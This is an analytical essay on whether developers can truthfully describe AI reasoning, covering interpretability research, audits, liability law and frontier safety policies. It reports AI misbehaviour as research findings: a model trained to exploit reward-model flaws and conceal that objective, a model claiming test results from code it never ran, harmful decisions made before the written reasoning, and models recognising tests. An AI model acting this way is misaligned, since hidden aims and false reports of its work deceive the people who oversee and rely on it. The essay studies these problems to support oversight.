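Mechanistic interpretability tries to answer that question by looking at a neural network's internal parts and how they interact. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares these activations to activity in the human brain, which is also hard to decode.

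Looking at one neuron at a time rarely helps, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers think this happens partly because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. For example, two neurons can represent law, music and hesitation as the pairs (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A value of −0.5 on the first neuron could mean music or hesitation. If only one concept is present, someone who knows the three patterns can identify it by looking at both neurons.

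Sparse autoencoders are programs that search for such patterns. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of patterns $d_i$ and tries to rebuild each activation $h$ from a few of them:

$$\min\;\Bigl\lVert h-\sum_i f_i\,d_i\Bigr\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i,\qquad f_i\ge 0$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty that keeps most of the amounts $f_i$ at zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers call each pattern a feature. A person or another AI system labels a feature by reading the passages in which it is most active. If they all concern Texas, the label is "Texas".

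In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the company had found at most about 3 per cent of the model's concepts.

A list of features is still only a list of parts. *Circuit Tracing* introduced a way to show how they interact, which its authors call an attribution graph. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They gave the model the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first, but the model could simply have memorised a similar sentence. To find out, the researchers:

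1. trained a replacement model in which 30 million features, found by a relative of the sparse autoencoder, stand in for most of the original's neurons;
2. ran the prompt and recorded every gap between the two models as an "error node", which nobody can interpret;
3. calculated how strongly each active feature affected other features and the answer, and drew the results as a graph;
4. deleted the minor connections and grouped similar features by hand.

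In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. These combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut around these two steps, so the model seems to have used both routes at once.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers also tested the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Given these results, one can truthfully say that the model used a representation of Texas to get from Dallas to Austin. The chain-of-thought experiments provide no comparable evidence about what happened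 inside a model.

The example is short, with a nine-word prompt and a one-word answer. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even their graphs cover only a small fraction of what the model did. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model draws on at each point, so a graph can't explain why the model used one fact in a file and not another.

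A failed search is particularly hard to interpret. The same researchers saw the model choose a rhyme before writing the line leading up to it in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the replacement model may have lacked the right features. A lender would have the same problem if it found no feature for ethnic origin in its model's activations and wanted to promise that ethnic origin played no part.

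The lender probably couldn't do this work anyway. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) lists the obstacles. Most methods need direct access to a model's weights and activations, which the makers of the strongest models usually keep private. Many studies explain only the next token, but the agent's recommendation is hundreds of tokens long. Using the tools also takes expertise that few people outside the field have.

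### Searching for a planted objective

A developer might accept less than a full account of each answer if it could find out whether a model has unintended aims. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this is possible in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. These reward models supposedly gave higher scores for odd features, such as chocolate in recipes, and the language model learned to add these features even where they made the answer worse for the user. It also learned not to reveal this objective when asked.

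Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three teams could inspect the weights and the training data, and they found the objective using sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and ordinary conversations with the model. The fourth team could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and failed. Amodei reports that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively.

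This is better evidence than most, because the organisers knew the right answer and the teams did not. But the teams knew there might well be something to find, and the objective had left clear traces in the training data. One team's failure also doesn't prove that searching without the weights is hopeless. The experiment supports a statement like "we searched for hidden objectives in this way and found none", but not "the model has no hidden objectives". Nobody knows how often these methods would miss an objective that arose by accident.

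### Translating activations into English

Anthropic has since found a more convenient way to look inside its models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with two copies of the model under study. One is trained to describe an activation in a few paragraphs, and the other is trained to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the paragraphs have to carry information about the original. The versions in the paper recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

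In one test, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The English readouts suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool and then relied on that figure, and an attribution graph supported this account. Anyone who read only the model's reply would have assumed that 491 came from the tool.

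The readouts can also be false. They usually get the general subject right but often mention names or quotations that aren't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and check them by other means. In one check, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a readout about a planned rhyme, turned the edited readout back into an activation and used it to steer the model. The rhyme changed about half the time. This is good evidence that readouts can capture something the model uses, but it doesn't establish that any particular sentence in a readout is true.

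*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states a further limit in its title. A readout may correctly identify what an activation represents at one point in the text, but it doesn't trace how the model arrived at that activation or what later layers did with it, which the graph for Dallas tries to do.

Anthropic already uses these readouts to examine its models before release. For Mythos 5.1, an investigating program built on Claude used them to look for differences between the model's internal state and what the model had written. In one case, the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version won decisively in its test runs, although the model could not run code. The readouts included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". In other cases, the readouts suggested that the model had decided on a harmful action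 before writing out its reasoning about whether to take it. If so, the chain of thought in those cases justified a decision the model had already made.

Anthropic didn't consider any of these findings a sign of significant misalignment, meaning a serious conflict between the model's aims and its developer's. These findings also can't show how common the behaviour is, because the company mostly examined transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, all the activations came from an early version of the model, and Claude did much of the sorting before people reviewed the results.

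Readers could also easily read too much into the wording. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, it wrote that its interpretability analyses indicated the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive" during some reckless or destructive acts. The evidence is that the model's activations represented the actions as breaking a rule, which makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely. Whether this amounts to awareness in the ordinary sense is a separate question, and a developer could leave it open by reporting only what the activations represented.

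Developers rely on such tools to different extents. OpenAI's discussion of how far people can monitor GPT-6 Astra mainly covers chains of thought and actions, and lists activation-based methods among the alternatives the company is investigating. According to VandeHei and Allen, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that tests Anthropic's safety methods, wrote in September that auditing models "is starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques.

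### When several explanations pass the same test

The California swap is an informal causal test, and researchers have a more general version called causal abstraction. They propose a simple algorithm, such as "find the state, then find its capital", and map each step to some part of the network's activations. To test the proposal, they run the network on two prompts, copy the activations that supposedly hold the state from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. If it does for nearly every pair of prompts, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

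This seems to be what a description requirement needs, since the algorithm is short enough to understand and the test involves the real network. But the result depends on which mappings the researchers allow. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can link any neural network to any algorithm. They also found mappings that scored perfectly on language models with random weights, although these models couldn't do the task of working out who receives something in sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

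Different prompts nearly always produce different activations, so a complicated enough mapping can identify the prompt and compute the algorithm's next step. The researchers then attribute to the network a computation that the mapping performed. Most studies prevent this by allowing only simple mappings, but their conclusions then assume that models store concepts in a simple way. That assumption is often plausible, but it may not hold for every concept that matters to a loan decision.

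Simple mappings don't guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. Some of the networks computed basic logical functions, such as "exactly one of A and B is true". One can calculate this by different steps, either as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A".

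Méloux and colleagues found that several parts of one network could each reproduce its behaviour, that a single part could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could pass the causal test. The usual criteria didn't single out one explanation. Nobody can list all the candidates for a large model, so it is unclear how serious the problem is there. A larger model might have fewer rival explanations because it has to handle many more inputs, or more because it has many more parts.

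An explanation needn't be unique to be useful for predicting or repairing a model. If two algorithms both predict how the model responds to every relevant change, a developer could rely on either. But the applicant who asks why the model recommended a refusal wants to know what happened, and two incompatible accounts can't both be true. The developer could still truthfully write that an algorithm predicts the model's responses to a stated set of interventions, as long as they don't call that algorithm *the* reasoning behind the recommendation.

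### Proofs about very small models

The strictest standard is a mathematical proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues studied small networks, built like language models, that read a few numbers and pick the largest. They wanted to prove that a given network answers correctly on at least a certain share of possible inputs.

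The simplest proof is to try every input. There are about 17 million lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, which a computer can check quickly. This proves exactly how accurate the network is, but it requires no understanding of how the network works. A compact proof has to handle many lists at once. For example, if someone can show from the weights that the network always gives more attention to larger numbers, one argument covers millions of lists. If they have misunderstood how the network works, the proof fails or guarantees a much lower accuracy. The length of the proof and the accuracy it guarantees therefore measure how well its author understands the network.

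Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding. But the networks contained small irregularities with no apparent pattern, and a short proof has to use the worst case for each one. These worst cases add up, so the guaranteed accuracy can be far below the real accuracy.

Their networks had a single layer and did one simple task. A large language model has dozens of layers and a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{50}$ possible inputs only ten tokens long, far too many to try. A correct loan recommendation is also much harder to define precisely enough for a proof than the largest of four numbers. Even with a perfect proof of accuracy, an applicant would not know why the model recommended refusing her.

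### What a developer could put in writing

The statements below concern a large model like Mythos 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. They run from the best supported to the least.

1. *"We trained the model in this way."* The developer has the records. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, followed by further training to make the model an assistant. This is true but brief, and outsiders mostly have to take it on trust.

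2. *"In this test, this version of the model behaved like this."* OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own past coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, and its monitoring program flagged 34 of the results for serious misbehaviour. The figure is sound as a record of that test. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, partly because the model's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in nearly a tenth of the runs.

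3. *"When we removed this fact, the model recommended refusal half as often."* Anyone who can run the same version many times can check this, even without the weights.

4. *"The model wrote this chain of thought before it answered."* A complete log proves it. The developer can add that the text is evidence of how the model reached its answer, provided it also discloses how often such texts leave out something important.

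5. *"On this prompt, the model went through Texas to get to Austin."* Interventions on the original model support this for short prompts that suit the method. The developer should mention how many prompts it tried and that other mechanisms were also at work.

6. *"The model's activations represented its test results as invented."* One readout is only a lead. The statement becomes credible if the theme recurs, another method agrees and the log confirms that the model never ran a test.

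7. *"The chain of thought contains everything that mattered."* Experiments have repeatedly found otherwise, so a developer shouldn't make this claim about a model's answers in general.

8. *"The model has no hidden objectives."* A developer can describe its search and report that it found nothing, but no existing search is known to catch every objective.

9. *"This is the complete reason the model acted as it did."* None of the methods described here can support this for a large model. Chains of thought leave things out, attribution graphs cover a small part of the calculation, and more than one algorithm may pass the same causal test. If a law required a statement of this kind before anyone could use such a model, no developer could honestly sign it.

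## Checking that a description is true

A developer could sign any of the nine statements about a large model while knowing it was false, or without having checked it. A description requirement therefore works only if someone can catch false descriptions. This is hard because the organisation that writes the description usually also controls the model, the records and the tools for explaining the model.

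### Explanations built to mislead

LIME and SHAP, two popular tools for dividing a score among its inputs, run altered copies of a person's file through the model. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a dishonest developer could exploit this. The altered copies often look unlike any real person's file, so a second model can learn to recognise them. The researchers built classifiers that discriminated against real people but switched to a harmless rule whenever a file looked artificial. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly used software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over.

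One classifier sorted 6,172 Florida defendants purely by race, and another sorted 1,000 German loan applicants purely by gender. The harmless rule used a made-up input unrelated to race for the defendants, and the size of loan payments relative to income for the loan applicants. The table gives the share of test cases in which the trick caused the decision to be attributed to the harmless input instead of race or gender.

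| Tool | Defendants (race) | Loan applicants (gender) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP | 84% | 85% |

For one defendant, LIME originally gave race a weight of −0.42 and every other input zero. After the attack, race had a weight of zero and the made-up input had 0.42.

The attack worked less well on SHAP. When the harmless rule used two made-up inputs, the attack removed race from first place for only 67 per cent of defendants. The classifiers designed to deceive SHAP's users also misclassified some real files as artificial, so they reproduced the original discriminatory decisions for only 91 per cent of defendants and 80 per cent of loan applicants.

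An examiner has several ways to catch this trick. The attack designed for LIME didn't work on SHAP, so using both tools helps. Searching the code could reveal the second model. Comparing the actual decisions by race would expose this classifier immediately, because its decisions depended only on race, although a real lender would presumably hide something subtler.

The trick might even defeat the simplest check, which is to change one entry in a file and run the network again. A dishonest lender could try to detect the altered file, although it is harder to recognise than LIME's copies, in which every entry shifts a little. An examiner who suspects this can compare real applicants who differ in only a few respects.

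A lender can mislead people without rigging its software. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) points out that a refused applicant wants an explanation that gives her grounds to contest the refusal, which the lender wants to avoid giving her. The paper reports more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant in the German loan data. All of them could be true, and the lender could pick the one least likely to cause trouble.

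The lender can also choose between models. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each model. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations for a classifier with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to tell from those for one trained on random labels. An expert therefore can't conclude that a model learned anything just because its explanation seems reasonable.

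Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations can't achieve the law's aims when the parties have opposed interests. They write that society has to forbid a black box if it is unwilling to give the user any discretion. But a regulator can remove much of that discretion by making a lender, for example, fix its explanation method and comparison group in advance. The lender could still choose a model whose explanations look good. That is less worrying, because an explanation of the model can still be true if the lender really uses it.

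Their practical advice is more persuasive. An examiner has to be able to run the model to check whether an explanation has anything to do with it. They argue that an examiner who can do this should ignore the lender's explanations and test directly for discrimination. This makes sense for discrimination, which shows up across many decisions. But an applicant whose file contains a stranger's missed payment still needs to know why she was refused, and the examiner can use the same access to check the reason she is given.

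### Inspection by a court or regulator

A company can often prevent a check by claiming trade secrecy. Since the EU court's ruling in the Austrian phone contract case, a company that makes this claim has had to show the disputed information to a regulator or court. A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* explains that the regulator or court then weighs the interests in each case, and that national law cannot decide the outcome in advance. Austrian law had excluded access where it would reveal trade secrets, and the EU court found this incompatible with the GDPR.

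A company can therefore no longer avoid review by calling its method secret, though the applicant may never see the material the judge saw. The law firm expects disputes about when and how companies should submit material, and more work for regulators.

Private inspection lets a judge examine a network while keeping it secret, but it doesn't make the network easier to understand. The judge therefore also needs an expert who can run the network on past cases, and the power to ask for more than the company chose to send. This process is slow to find false descriptions because it starts only when someone complains.

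### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor could check the lender's descriptions routinely. She would pick 300 refusal letters at random, run the stored files through the stored version of the network, and confirm that the estimates match those on record. She would then recalculate the reasons using the method the lender had published. If 1 per cent of all the lender's letters gave the wrong reasons, the chance of finding none in the sample would be

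$$(1-0.01)^{300}\approx 0.05.$$

If the auditor found no errors in her sample, that would be fairly strong evidence that fewer than one letter in a hundred is wrong. She must choose the letters herself and be able to run the network. Because the estimates match, the lender is unlikely to have given her a different model for the audit. She can show that the lender followed the published method, but not that the method was the best one.

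The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the first American law to require independent audits of AI developers, doesn't clearly provide this kind of access. It covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using over $10^{26}$ calculations, so a lender's scoring network is far outside its scope. From 1 January 2028, these companies must hire an independent auditor every year. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings.

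The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. No provision specifically covers running the model or examining its weights. An auditor could argue that both are reasonably necessary, and a developer could reply that the audit is about whether it followed its procedures.

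The auditor has the better argument, because the audit covers the whole section of the Act that requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and that section also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor can hardly judge whether "our model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon" is false just by reading the company's documents about the model.

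Few people will see the full audit findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the Act exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to obtain some. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general may have to decide whether to sue using a report from which the developer has redacted the most important findings.

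### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have often had to rely on what developers tell them. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic to assess how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. This information included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. Anthropic could then review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.

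METR disclosed all this, which is unusual. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out what access the auditors had and whether they had conflicts of interest. Readers of such a report can't tell whether the auditors examined the model or only the company's account of it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that each leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's, so that they can verify its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and commits Anthropic to the arrangement whatever its competitors do. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" in Anthropic's own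 reports, which run to hundreds of pages.

METR's later work at Anthropic shows what such access can reveal. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI had sped up research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

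The public sentence was consistent with the company's best estimate, but nobody outside the company could have known how close that estimate was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models was low, and also considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

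According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. The public now has to trust METR's reading of the evidence instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement because METR isn't selling the model. But Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily and could withdraw it, whereas a bank can't opt out of supervision.

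An evaluator with an employee's access can find out whether the company ran the tests it reports and whether it left out any with unfavorable results. But even with this access, she can't confirm a complete account of a large model's reasoning, because the company's own researchers have no method for producing one.

### Lies, careless claims and honest mistakes

American authorities already act against companies that make false claims about their AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, announced settlements totalling $400,000 with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had told clients that it used AI to turn their data into investment decisions, but the Commission said it had no such capability. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, took action against Workado for advertising its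 detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. In tests the agency cited, the detector was 53 per cent accurate on general text.

Texas settled a case in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records. The company had advertised a rate of fewer than one severe "hallucination", or invented statement, per 100,000. The state's attorney general thought this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to disclose how it defines and calculates any such figure it advertises.

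These companies got into trouble for boasting and could have avoided it by saying nothing. A description requirement requires companies to say something, so more of them will make statements that turn out to be wrong, for reasons very different from boasting.

Suppose the lender tells an applicant that her shopping habits played no part in the refusal, and this is false. The lender is lying if it knows that the network uses her card spending. It is negligent if it copied the sentence from the software firm's brochure and never ran a test. It made an honest mistake if it tested the network with the best available methods, found no effect, and learned two years later from a better method that there was one.

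Negligence, even without dishonesty, can be enough for a private lawsuit. DLA Piper's *Explainability, misrepresentation, and the commercialization of artificial intelligence* (2024) lists what someone must prove for negligent misrepresentation. The two sides must have a special relationship that creates a duty of care, the statement must be untrue or misleading, and the speaker must have been careless. The other person must also have reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The applicant would probably fail on the last two points, unless she spent money fixing something that was never the problem. The law firm recommends protecting against such claims by giving users explanations that help them judge an AI system's output. This works only if the explanation is reliable, since a false one could itself be a misrepresentation.

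The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, bars developers of the largest AI models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Those developers with over $500 million in revenue also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith if they were also "reasonable under the circumstances". The Illinois Act copies these rules almost word for word.

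A developer is exempt under SB 53 only if it acted reasonably and in good faith, so the law punishes lies and carelessness but not honest mistakes. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators added the exemption while considering the bill and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. The maximum is now $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek the penalty. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one can break the ban without facing this fine.

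SB 53 wouldn't help the applicant who was refused a loan, because a false reason for the refusal has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. It might not catch a statement like "not yet by a factor of 2" either, because a company could defend it as reasonable by pointing to its own central estimate.

A statement can be right even though its author lacked good grounds for it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that METR would probably have rejected the conclusion of an earlier Anthropic risk report based on the report's evidence alone, but agreed with it because of evidence that appeared later. A rule that looks only at whether a description was false would miss this case, so an auditor should also ask what the company knew when it signed.

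### Which standard to use

The simplest standard would be strict liability, under which a company pays for any false description, even if it took care to be accurate. Regulators would not have to prove what anyone knew or should have known, but companies would have a reason to write as little as possible. A cautious lender would write "Our model considers your financial circumstances", which can never be shown to be false, rather than the more useful "Without the missed payment, your estimate would have been 9 per cent", which an auditor could disprove in seconds if it were wrong.

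A rule can prevent much of this by specifying what a description has to contain. American credit law already does so when it rejects "you failed our score" as a reason. The Texas settlement did so for error rates. Researchers have drawn up a similar standard for reports on chemical and biological risk tests, called STREAM, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses it to examine what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind put in their reports on three models and what they left out. For the lender, the minimum could be:

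- the version of the network, and every input with its source and date;
- how often loan officers overrule it;
- the main reasons for the refusal, with the method and comparison group the lender chose in advance;
- how often another reasonable method would have given different reasons;
- what the lender tested for and couldn't determine.

A list of the minimum a description must include is only useful if an auditor can test each item. The EU AI Act requires a description of the system's "general logic", which is too vague to test. Companies will also tend to disclose only the minimum, so someone has to update the list as methods improve.

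Strict liability suits some items on this list but not others. The lender can look up the version, the inputs and how often the system is overruled in its own records. If it gets one of these materially wrong, it should pay a penalty whatever its intentions, because otherwise it could benefit from keeping poor records. The methods for identifying the reasons for a refusal are imperfect, so California's standard is better for those, provided that "reasonable" means the lender ran the required tests. Anyone who lies about either kind of item should pay a much larger penalty.

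An honest mistake is a good defence against a fine, but a lender should still have to put things right, because the applicant has the wrong letter. Once it learns that its description is false, the lender should have to correct it, stop using the network until it has, and review the applications it refused for the wrong reasons.

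## Comparison with release decided by tests and with safety cases

A description requirement blocks systems that nobody can describe, but a bad system can still pass if someone describes it honestly. The lender, for example, could send every refused applicant an accurate letter and still be refusing the wrong people. Release tests and safety cases deal with harm more directly.

An evaluation gate is a rule that a system may be released only if it gets certain results on certain tests, both specified beforehand. Nobody has to explain how the system produced those results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer has to reach a conclusion about safety and persuade whoever decides on release that it is right.

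Suppose a hospital group wants a coding agent, built on a large language model, to maintain its pharmacy software. The agent reads bug reports, edits the code and deploys about 10,000 changes a year, and a bad change could print the wrong dose on a label. A description requirement would oblige the group to state what the agent contributes, what information it uses and how it gets from a bug report to a repair. An evaluation gate would require the agent to complete a set of trial repairs without breaking anything important. A safety case would require someone to argue that patients won't come to harm, and the trial repairs would be only part of the evidence.

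### The companies' own thresholds

AI companies wrote the best-known evaluation gates for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve such policies and starts with their capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new safeguards. The tests for these thresholds measure dangerous skills, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, so a high score indicates greater risk.

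OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open up new ways. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. A group of the company's own leaders recommends which safeguards to require. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework commits the company to little because it doesn't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and the word "sufficiently" does leave that open.

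OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company's tests and experts could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company had not shown that Astra had these capabilities. This is a sensible way to treat doubt, since otherwise a weak test would work in the developer's favour. GPT-6 Astra has since gone on sale, so these thresholds determine what the company has to do before release rather than prohibit it.

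Google DeepMind combines a gate with a safety case. The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1 (April 2026), also uses capability levels. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, no model can go on broad release until an internal body has approved a documented safety case. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version an improvement but finds its governance section thin, and notes that it still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Google DeepMind therefore both writes and judges the safety case for a model it wants to sell.

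Anthropic has moved furthest from a simple pass-or-fail rule for release. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. It has two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems in a position to sabotage high-stakes work, and one for AI that automates research. Once a model crosses a threshold, the policy recommends that the developer make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely.

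That recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following it alone. The company lists other measures that it plans to take whatever its competitors do. In earlier versions, it promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of other developers. In the new version, it does promise to delay a model for lack of a strong argument in some situations, such as when it has a model that can automate research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

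The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If their reasons for going ahead depend heavily on the risk that competitors create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, examines the February rewrite that introduced this approach and concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. That may be right, but the public has less protection when the company can go ahead because its competitors are doing so.

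Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold also takes judgement. Anthropic counts its research threshold as met if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company sees or expects AI progress at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. In the policy's example, more computing power and better algorithms normally produce a ninefold improvement in a year. Twice the pace would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement.

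No test measures this directly. In February, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that an earlier version of the threshold had been met required assessments "more subjective than we would like". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company announced on 10 November that it had met the current version, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But the November decision was a forecast, which outsiders can't check by running the tests again.

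### A government that could block a model

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that companies should no longer have the final decision on releasing their models. He compares the most capable models to aircraft and would model their regulation on agencies like America's Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other risks arrive sooner.

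If the tests showed unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei would limit the power to those four risks and add protections against political favouritism. He preferred transparency laws in 2023 and 2024, when regulators knew less about what to test for. He expects to want stricter rules if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

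In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or testers they license would test and audit the models.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement.
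5. Legislation would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle goes further than the June proposal. Under it, the government could block the training and internal use of a model as well as its sale, Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. This would close a large gap, since a check at the point of sale would not cover a model that its developer uses only to build the next one. For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model may help improve future models. On the day the essay appeared, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up.

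Amodei also opposes letting companies use passing a test as a legal defence. He writes, in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that complying with AI legislation should not protect them from liability for harm. Otherwise a developer that knew of a danger the official tests had missed would have less reason to fix it.

He wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary decisions about blocking. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports giving the government this power but doubts that it can avoid contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. Lifland is probably right. A good process can require officials to publish their reasons and let companies appeal, but it can't determine how much evidence of safety is enough.

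None of the five principles requires a description of what the system does, although the same essay acknowledges that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well its developers can look inside it. The comparison with aviation supports asking for more than tests. An aircraft maker has to give the regulator its design and calculations along with the results of test flights. Engineers can calculate the load at which a wing will break, then check the result by loading a real wing until it breaks. Nobody can calculate which prompt will make a language model misbehave, so an AI regulator would have to rely on tests far more heavily than an aviation regulator does.

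### What a pass proves

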